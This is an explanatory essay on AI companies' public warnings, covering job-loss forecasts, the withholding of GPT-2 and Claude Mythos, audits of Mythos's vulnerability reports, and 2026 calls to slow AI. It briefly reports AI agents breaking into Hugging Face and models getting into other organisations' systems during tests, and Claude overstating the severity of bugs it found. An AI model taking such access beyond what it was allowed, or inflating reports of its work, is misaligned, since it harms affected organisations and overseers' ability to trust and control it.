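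The Stanford team does not claim that AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that other economists blamed interest rates, remote work, or overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. The gap remained when the team left out technology firms and adjusted for interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But it shrank when the team accounted for education. Some of the trends also began before many people used generative AI, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP data.

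Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead. They used the government's household survey to follow Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree through June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. The group's unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking, or had not yet started, did not change the result.

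Both studies can be right. A graduate who can't find a programming job and takes one in a less exposed occupation disappears from the exposed group in the payroll data, but never counts as unemployed for long. Amodei predicts both fewer junior office jobs and mass unemployment. There is some evidence that junior office jobs are declining, but almost none of mass unemployment.

Other research mostly points to the same group of workers. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reported that Goldman Sachs examined more than 800 occupations in developed economies and found that exposure to AI slowed job growth over three times as much for entry-level workers as for the whole workforce. The Bank of Korea found that 268,000 of the 285,000 jobs lost by South Koreans aged 15 to 29 since 2022 were in highly exposed industries, while workers in their fifties gained jobs in those industries.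 Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds* reported that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis linked about a third of the rise in unemployment among Americans aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills. That finding is about the skills employers want from applicants, so it doesn't show that AI is doing the work.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that unemployment stood at 4.2 percent and had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. McCrory did acknowledge weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, and Anthropic is an example. Junior employees' share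 of its technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, according to a company report described in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, although it was still hiring more technical staff overall.

None of the deadlines has passed, but Amodei's forecast can come true only if job losses speed up sharply. Young people's employment in exposed occupations has shrunk by about 3 percent a year since late 2022. To halve by May 2030, it would have to shrink by about 14 percent a year from June 2026. The comparison is rough because these occupations are not exactly the ones Amodei had in mind.

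Job losses could still accelerate, and the calm so far is weak evidence that they won't. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three scenarios up to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the modest one, AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment. In the extreme one, it leaves nearly one in five "cognitive" workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) without a job. The scenarios barely diverge before 2028, so the figures for 2026 would look much the same in all three.

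### Layoffs and investment

Critics argue that forecasts of job losses cause harm even if AI can't do the work. An executive who wants to cut staff for ordinary reasons can present the cuts as modernisation, which is known as "AI washing". Sam Altman has himself complained about it. The employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 American job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025, but that count depends on the reasons employers choose to give. Olson cites a survey of 6,000 executives in which 90 percent of businesses reported no effect of AI on employment over three years.

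Other managers may sincerely believe the forecasts and act too early. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* quotes Cory Doctorow's prediction that many people will lose their jobs because "an AI salesman can convince their credulous bosses" to replace them with software that cannot do the work. Axios disclosed in its Amodei article that its managers had to explain why AI would not be doing a job before they could fill it. If many companies do this, junior hiring will fall partly because employers expect AI to improve, and a forecast of fewer junior jobs will be partly self-fulfilling. This would also make the payroll figures harder to interpret.

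Forecasts also help justify investment. Anthropic's prospectus valued the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion a year, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. The venture investor Alex Brunicki had explained to Fortune (2026) in August that if Claude replaces people's work from start to finish, its market is essentially the labour market. But the prospectus described the near-term opportunity as making knowledge workers more productive. Anthropic thus gave investors a gentler account than Amodei had given the public, which is odd if the job forecast was mainly meant to attract investors. However, lawyers tend to make prospectuses cautious, and a $40 trillion market can attract investors without much alarming language.

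Truthdig goes further, arguing that AI companies need something close to the extreme scenario to repay their investors. It also wrongly claims that all three of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios put millions out of work. In the modest one, unemployment rises by fewer than 200,000 Americans. The article's better objection comes from the Dutch economist Servaas Storm, who asks who would buy the extra output if so many workers had lost their pay. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this effect, in which falling demand causes further job losses.

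In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, an essay for the Law and Political Economy Project, Scherer makes the most complete argument that overestimating AI is itself the economic danger. Scherer reasons that belief in an imminent transformation has drawn enormous sums into data centres, increasingly through debt. Many of the loans fall due within a few years. If the transformation comes later than lenders expect, or never, borrowers will default, share prices will fall, and ordinary workers will lose jobs and savings in the resulting crash. Politicians who repeat the forecasts, even as critics, make this worse. Scherer's example is a report by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff, criti-hype in Vinsel's terms, which warned that AI could replace 97 million jobs, a figure that came largely from asking ChatGPT.

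Scherer's case against the technology is outdated. He treats language models as producers of plausible nonsense and relies on a 2025 experiment in which AI slowed programmers down, but models have improved enormously since then. His argument about debt still holds because it depends on timing. Railways, for example, transformed the nineteenth century but still ruined many of their investors.

### The case for speaking up

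Amodei answers the accusation of hype by saying that companies have a duty to be honest about what they are building, and that sceptics should ask, "Well, what if they're right?" If he is right and keeps quiet, students will train for jobs that are about to disappear, and governments will face a surge in claims with unemployment systems that were already overwhelmed during the pandemic. If he speaks and is wrong, some students will avoid good careers and some employers will freeze hiring needlessly. Silence looks more harmful if his forecast is at all likely, but he should still show how he reached any number he gives.

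Amodei and Altman have also proposed taxes and transfers. Amodei suggested to Axios a "token tax" of perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, and admitted that it was not in his economic interest. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, taxes on robots and a four-day work week. In its June 2026 economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed investment accounts for all working-age Americans, funded partly with shares in AI companies, and insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work. If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic would support longer unemployment benefits and rules to make firms displace workers more slowly.

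These proposals are some evidence of sincerity, since a tax on revenue and limits on displacement would both cost Anthropic money. But Anthropic risks little by proposing them while nobody is about to enact them, and the government would pay for the wage insurance. Axios wrote that the token tax could raise trillions of dollars. A 3 percent tax would raise $1 trillion a year only if AI companies had annual revenue of about $33 trillion, which is not far below Anthropic's estimate for all the knowledge work in the world. Olson suspects that the offers of help are part of the pitch, and cites old research suggesting that speakers who admit weaknesses are more persuasive.

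### Sincere, useful, and right or wrong

Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview that "pretty much all humans" would become permanently unemployable. The interview was published four days before the company's shares began trading. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable”*, pointed out that Anthropic pays its staff partly in equity, so Lin stood to gain if investors thought its AI was powerful. But Lin also urged companies to slow AI research to about a quarter of its current pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become 'Permanently Unemployable'*. Someone trying to raise the share price would be unlikely to ask for that. Lin probably believes the forecast, but that is little evidence that it is correct.

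Amodei may believe his own forecast because AI has taken over much of the work that junior engineers used to do at his company, and he expects law firms and banks to follow. He would be right if other employers are only a few years behind, but Anthropic's experience may not carry over, because its staff know the tools unusually well and software is easier to test than legal advice. A bank that buys Claude in 2026 pays the same price whether or not he is right, and does so long before May 2030. Strong sales therefore show at most that customers found the forecast believable.

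Commercial usefulness is also a poor guide to motive because the opposite message is useful too. McCrory's finding that AI has not raised unemployment reassures politicians who might restrict AI and workers who might refuse to use it. If Anthropic gains from both its chief executive's warnings and its economist's finding, the gain cannot explain why either of them spoke.

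## Models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos in 2026

A company can forecast job losses and keep selling its product, but it loses sales, at least for a while, if it refuses to release a model. A refusal therefore looks like better evidence that the company believes its own warning. OpenAI refused to release the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Critics called both decisions publicity stunts. Some of the same people were behind both. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark put their names to OpenAI's announcement and later helped found Anthropic.

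### GPT-2

GPT-2 continued any text a user typed in. OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced that the public would get only a much smaller version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online.

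OpenAI heavily qualified its GPT-2 announcement. It called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It reported that getting a good sample took a few tries, that the model produced reasonable samples only about half the time even on familiar subjects, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI also knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

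The headlines left out the doubts. The Independent published Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019) the next day, although the creators' announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release". The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, written when Mythos appeared seven years later, still quotes the phrase as OpenAI's own declaration.

OpenAI had no text generator on sale, so the publicity could not bring it customers, but it could help with hiring. The announcement ended by inviting job applications. The publicity may also have impressed investors, whom OpenAI soon needed. The nonprofit set up a profit-making arm that March and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July.

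Researchers disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an appeal to publish the model, said that impressive research from OpenAI was unsurprising and that only the refusal to share it made the announcement special. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post from the teaching group fast.ai, made the case for release because few people had yet argued it carefully. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had become easier to make than ever, at a time when people relied on social media for the truth.

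GPT-2's abilities were real by the standards of the time. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching an earlier system's output in 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and being "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. The better objection was that withholding the model would achieve little. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said a gradual release would not be very useful because the work was too easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent.

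OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Huyen was therefore right about how easily others could replicate it. But OpenAI did not yet know of anyone who had published a full-size copy, and two of the teams, one at the AI company Hugging Face and one from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had deliberately followed OpenAI's example. The Decoder reported that alternatives had become available by November.

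Meanwhile, OpenAI gathered some evidence about the danger. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not know of every threat.

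This finding applies mainly to the smaller versions, since the public did not yet have the full model. It is still useful evidence, because the 774-million version had been public since August and was almost as convincing. Cornell's readers rated its text's credibility 6.72 out of 10, against 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI's fears were therefore exaggerated, at least in the short run. But OpenAI had published samples, described the model's failures and admitted its doubts, so the charge of hype fits the headlines much better than it fits the announcement.

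### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos for a more specific reason. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, described Claude Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the mistakes in software that let attackers in. It said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including "some in every major operating system and web browser". Later, it referred to thousands in every major operating system and browser "along with a range of other important pieces of software", which a hurried reader could take to mean thousands in each.

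Anthropic gave examples of the flaws Mythos had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that allowed anyone to crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote a working attack that exploited it. The Decoder reported that in a test on known Firefox flaws, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, produced two.

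Anthropic did not plan to release Claude Mythos to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers obtained similar models. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It hoped to sell models of the same class widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous uses.

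The partners were also customers, who would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote once their free use ran out. That was five times what Anthropic later charged for Opus 4.8, its next most advanced model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were among the partners, also stood to earn money by selling access. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for its flotation less than two months after the announcement. Anthropic gave up general sales for a time, but it gained global attention and a trial of its most expensive product at some of the world's largest companies.

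Anthropic gave outsiders far more evidence about Mythos than it had given about the 2025 spying campaign. It published technical details of some flaws that developers had already fixed, and hashes for many other flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code to check that it matches. A match shows that Anthropic had written down a finding by a certain date and hasn't changed it since, but not that the finding is correct.

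Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz", but he expected the caution was justified this time. The comparison with GPT-2 supports that expectation, because OpenAI had worried about what people might do with fluent text, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws in specific programs.

### Small models and the showcased flaws

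One of the best-known objections to the announcement, Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, already needed a correction two days after the announcement. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. He tested whether small, cheap models could also find flaws that Anthropic had showcased. He extracted the faulty function, a short self-contained piece of code, from FreeBSD, told eight models that it handled data arriving from a network, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

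The OpenBSD flaw was harder because spotting it requires reasoning about how very large numbers overflow. One of the eight models worked out the whole problem and another got most of the way. A third, which had diagnosed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, rated the OpenBSD code "robust". Fort concluded that ability in this field is "jagged", with no single best model, and that the system built around a model matters more than the model.

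Then a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it reported a vulnerability there too. Fort repeated the test with seven models and published the results. The models had found the flaw in the faulty code every time, but in 13 of 19 runs they also reported a flaw in the repaired code. Only one model was right in every run on both versions.

This matters because almost all the code in a typical program is safe. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one is faulty. A model that raised a false alarm on two thirds of the safe ones would return over 6,600 false reports along with the real one. Those error rates probably exaggerate the problem, since code that has just had a flaw repaired looks more suspicious than most. But even a false alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about a hundred false reports for each correct one, and somebody would have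 to check them all.

A person who gives a model a single function has already done most of the search. The request is also a hint, because people seldom ask whether a randomly chosen function is secure. Fort's prompts sometimes hinted at the type of mistake too. Many flaws arise from interactions between distant parts of a program, so a model working alone has to work out which parts interact before it can find the flaw.

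Fort acknowledged most of this. He called his results an upper bound on what the small models could do unaided, and he did not deny that Mythos was very capable. He answered that a well-designed system automatically picks out promising pieces of code and feeds them to a model, and that Anthropic's system works in much the same way. AISLE's record supports this better than the experiment does. Since mid-2025 the company had used models from several developers to find more than 180 vulnerabilities that outsiders confirmed, in over 30 projects. AISLE has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells the system and not the model.

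The gap between Mythos and the small models was clearer in writing an attack than in spotting the flaw. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw let an intruder send only about 304 at a time. Mythos split the instructions across 15 requests. When Fort explained the obstacle to the small models, none proposed this solution, though several proposed others, which he did not test. His study is good evidence that Mythos was not the only model that could spot flaws. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that Mythos was unusually good at exploiting them, which was the more dangerous skill.

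### The British tests and Schneier's objections

The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The first test was a set of exercises in which the model had to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at the expert level. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

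The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version of Mythos had finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three.

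The simulated networks had no defenders watching them, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access. It described the model as "a step up" in a field that was already improving fast. In November 2025 it had estimated that AI's hacking abilities doubled every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. Anthropic's warning was thus well founded, but within weeks of the announcement Mythos was not the only model that posed the danger.

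The security expert Bruce Schneier accepted that the danger was real but objected to how little anyone could check. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) compared the announcement to "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Anthropic had reported that outside contractors agreed with 89 percent of the model's severity ratings, but had not disclosed how often Mythos raised false alarms in its unfiltered output. Without that figure, readers could not tell whether the model replaced skilled researchers or gave them thousands of bad leads.

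Schneier and Lie called the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness" and did not consider the announcement a stunt. They were more troubled that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. The partners mostly made widely used software, which was probably covered best in Mythos's training. Makers of medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems had to wait, and an attacker who knew one of those fields well could use such a model against them. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, access for academic researchers, and a legal duty to publish overall performance figures.

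### Counting the flaws

Anthropic published fuller figures on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two grades. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, accounted for 400 of them. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Anthropic did not give their severity and listed them separately from the 10,000, though people often include them in that total. The 271 were still a large advance on the 22 that the older Opus 4.6 had found in a two-week project, described in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

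Outsiders cannot check most of the 10,000, because a company such as Microsoft or Cisco can quietly fix a flaw in its own software in the next update without publicly mentioning Mythos. The measurable part of the project is Anthropic's own search of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws there and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those and found that 91 percent were real but only 62 percent deserved one of the top two grades. Anthropic therefore had about 1,100 confirmed serious flaws in open-source software, and the rest of its "thousands" depended on partners' reports or the model's own estimates.

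In April, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, found 40 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) credited to Anthropic's researchers, and only one that explicitly mentioned Glasswing. Its November audit, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found that of 37,966 claimed findings, Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. VulnCheck wrote that this "looks like a staggering failure".

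Those three figures are counts of different things. The table lists them with the other figures from Anthropic's dashboard (2026) as of 2 November, with the percentages recalculated.

| Figure | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 37,966 candidates | every crash or suspected flaw that Claude models produced, before any check | |
| 6,376 reviewed | candidates that outside security firms examined | 16.8% of candidates |
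| 6,009 confirmed | reviewed findings that the firms judged real | 94.2% of reviewed |
| 5,087 reported | findings sent to the software's maintainers | 13.4% of candidates |
| 629 patched | reported findings for which maintainers released a repair | 12.4% of reported, 1.7% of candidates |
| 7,349 ledger entries | findings for which Anthropic has published a hash | 19.4% of candidates |
| 217 marked fixed | ledger entries with the status "fixed" | 3.0% of ledger entries, 0.6% of candidates |

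VulnCheck's comparison of 217 with 37,966 gives a success rate of 0.6 percent. But maintainers cannot repair flaws that nobody has told them about, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087, of which maintainers had repaired 629, or about one in eight. That is still low, but twice the share in May, when Coopersmith (2026) passed on figures of 97 repairs for 1,596 reports in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

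Patrick Cornelißen, who runs the German site KIberblick, checked the audit against Anthropic's pages two days after it appeared. He confirmed in *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) that VulnCheck had copied the numbers correctly, but objected to its interpretation. The figure of 217 covers only the repairs marked "fixed" in the ledger, out of 629 in total. The gap probably exists because Anthropic waits some weeks after a repair to reveal the flaw's details, to give users time to update.

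The choice between the ledger and the dashboard changes the trend in fixes even more than the total. VulnCheck reported that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and just 15 fixes, which is true of the ledger. On the dashboard, however, fixes rose by 208, from 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629. Patrick Garrity, who wrote both audits, had noticed the mismatch in September and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger carefully, but he still used its lower figure in November.

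"Made public" also overstates what Anthropic disclosed. Most of the 7,349 entries show a hash and perhaps a severity rating, without naming the program or describing the flaw. The ledger can't include every fix that partners made, because Mozilla alone reported 271 in one version of Firefox and the whole ledger marks only 217 entries as fixed.

Garrity also challenged Anthropic's count of 94.2 percent of findings as true positives, because the ledger listed far more duplicates than fixes. He took the duplicates as a sign that other people had discovered the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "duplicate" for a flaw that Claude had found twice, and puts rediscoveries of known flaws under "withdrawn", which had 419 entries. The audit variously gives the number of duplicates as 1,654, 1,670 and "thousands". The correct reading is still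 somewhat unfavorable to Anthropic, which admitted that it had already sent many of the duplicates to maintainers, so they were receiving the same flaw more than once.

Cornelißen pointed out a different weakness in the 94.2 percent figure, which covers only the one sixth of candidates that outside firms have examined. Anthropic sends the firms the candidates it considers most serious first, so the share of real flaws among the rest may well be lower. The firms also count a flaw as real if somebody already knew of it or if the maintainers see no reason to fix it. The figure partly answers Schneier and Lie's question about false alarms, but the rate for the model's unfiltered output remains unknown.

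The best evidence of exaggeration comes from severity ratings. In September, Garrity compared the ratings that Claude and the maintainers had given the same findings. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way. Anthropic had based its April announcement on the number of serious flaws, and judging by the maintainers' ratings, Claude graded far too many as serious.

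The weakest argument in the audit is that the flaws have not proved dangerous. VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and knew of attacks using only two of them. But Anthropic reports flaws privately so that developers can fix them before attackers find out. If that works, hardly any of them will be used in attacks. The danger Anthropic described would come from attackers using a similar model to find flaws that nobody had reported, and a list of Anthropic's own reports cannot measure that danger.

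Cornelißen noted that VulnCheck promotes its own products at the end of the audit. He also has a competing interest, since he runs a small AI scanning project. It had reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers had repaired 80 percent of them. He credits this repair rate to checking every finding before a maintainer sees it, and he agrees with VulnCheck that Anthropic has put too much of the work on maintainers. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went out without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked reports.

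### What the curl maintainer found

Daniel Stenberg can judge the reports better than most people. He leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that has more than twenty billion installations, including on every smartphone. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code that somebody with access to the model ran for him in May. The scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, his team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real, low-severity vulnerability.

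Stenberg concluded that the hype about Mythos "was primarily marketing". Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and he saw no sign that Mythos was much better. He admitted that the comparison was not quite fair, because the earlier tools had removed the easy bugs, and that curl was only one program. Curl is also one of the most thoroughly tested programs in existence, so it was a poor place to look for many new flaws. He still sounded almost as alarmed as Anthropic about AI in general, writing that all modern models were good at finding security problems and that projects which did not use them were giving attackers time to find the flaws first.

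He got a larger sample in November, when curl joined a service that Anthropic had opened to open-source projects the month before. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that Anthropic's first email disclosed 45 vulnerabilities. His team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. VulnCheck's audit, written before the team had finished, counted 19 rejections among the first 34 reports.

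Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing, but only one in nine was a vulnerability. Stenberg judged the reports to be high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The proportion was low partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic had not presented the findings as dangerous, since it graded 44 of them low severity and one medium. The reports still took a small team several days to handle, and Stenberg is considering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remain so trivial.

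His two posts support a narrower charge than the one he made in May: Claude finds real mistakes, even in code that experts have examined for decades, but overstates their significance. Such overstatement benefits a company that advertises how many vulnerabilities its model has found.

### How the models reached the public

On 2 June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, this time including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It wrote that a general release would need very strong safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet created.

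One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that anyone could buy. Its filters passed most requests about hacking or dangerous biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic also released the same model without some of the filters, as Mythos 5. Only approved partners could use that version. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in under three months (the actual gap was nine weeks).

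Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company released Fable 5 because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". Anthropic had tested the filters at length against attempts to bypass them. The filters may have been almost ready on 2 June, which would make that day's statement misleadingly gloomy. If they were not, the company came to trust them very quickly, about a week after filing to sell shares. Outsiders had no independent test of the filters to show which explanation was right. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and Penn advised customers to give it their most challenging work.

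The quick release does not by itself show that the April warning was insincere. Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to sell such models once it could block their most dangerous uses, and the filters were meant to stop hacking, the danger it had named. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI eventually published exactly what it had withheld, and nobody could recall it afterward. But Anthropic's delay was short for its purpose of giving defenders a head start. Less than three weeks before the release, open-source maintainers had fixed only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

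Within days of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said that it too would withhold a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public, as Schneier and Lie noted. After a government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for part of June, Anthropic gradually widened access, while some of its staff came to fear that its newer internal models were too unsafe to release. On 6 October it replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three levels of access to its most capable models, for which any qualified security team can apply.

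## The resignation, the calls to slow down and Anthropic's flotation, autumn 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both took a first step towards selling shares to the public, and both said that the world might need a way to slow AI down. The warnings grew more alarming as Anthropic's flotation approached. Critics had long accused AI companies of predicting catastrophe to impress investors, and investors would soon set Anthropic's value on the stock market.

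### Two filings and two warnings

On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of share sales. On 4 June its in-house research group, the Anthropic Institute, published "When AI Builds Itself". According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay about the two documents, the Institute reported that Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's software. The Institute recommended that the world preserve "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

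The Institute was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. New models might then arrive faster than anyone could test them. Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic considered this plausible but uncertain. The following Monday, OpenAI predicted that it would happen by March 2028, and treated it as a goal. It also suggested an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary". Neither company offered to slow down alone. Anthropic wanted a pause only if no competitor would take advantage of it, which looked almost impossible to ensure. Both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks.

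Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or using warnings as advertising. Gary Marcus told reporters that the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm public hostility to AI. His theory is different, because it holds that offering restraint makes the company look responsible. It fits the June proposals better, since a company gives up nothing by offering a slowdown that depends on everyone else's agreement. But the timing is weak evidence for either theory, because OpenAI had been asking since 2023 for an international authority that could limit the growth of AI's abilities.

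### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The same month, employees of the leading AI companies were signing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A GitHub user saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

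On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In his thread, quoted at length in Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and added that this was "not a marketing stunt". He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. By the next evening, his post had more than 115 million views.

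Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with the researcher who resigned. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also admitted Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to The State of AI, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10 percent.

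Coxon had less to gain than almost anyone else who issued such a warning. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before they own any shares. By leaving two months early, he gave up stock in a company about to go public. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had just accused it of the same irresponsibility. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he meant what he wrote. It is weaker evidence of wrongdoing at Anthropic, because he also told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise on safety. He feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later.

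Hubinger's interests were different, because he was staying at a company that pays its staff partly in shares. But telling future shareholders that the company has no plan for its central technical problem is unlikely to raise the share price.

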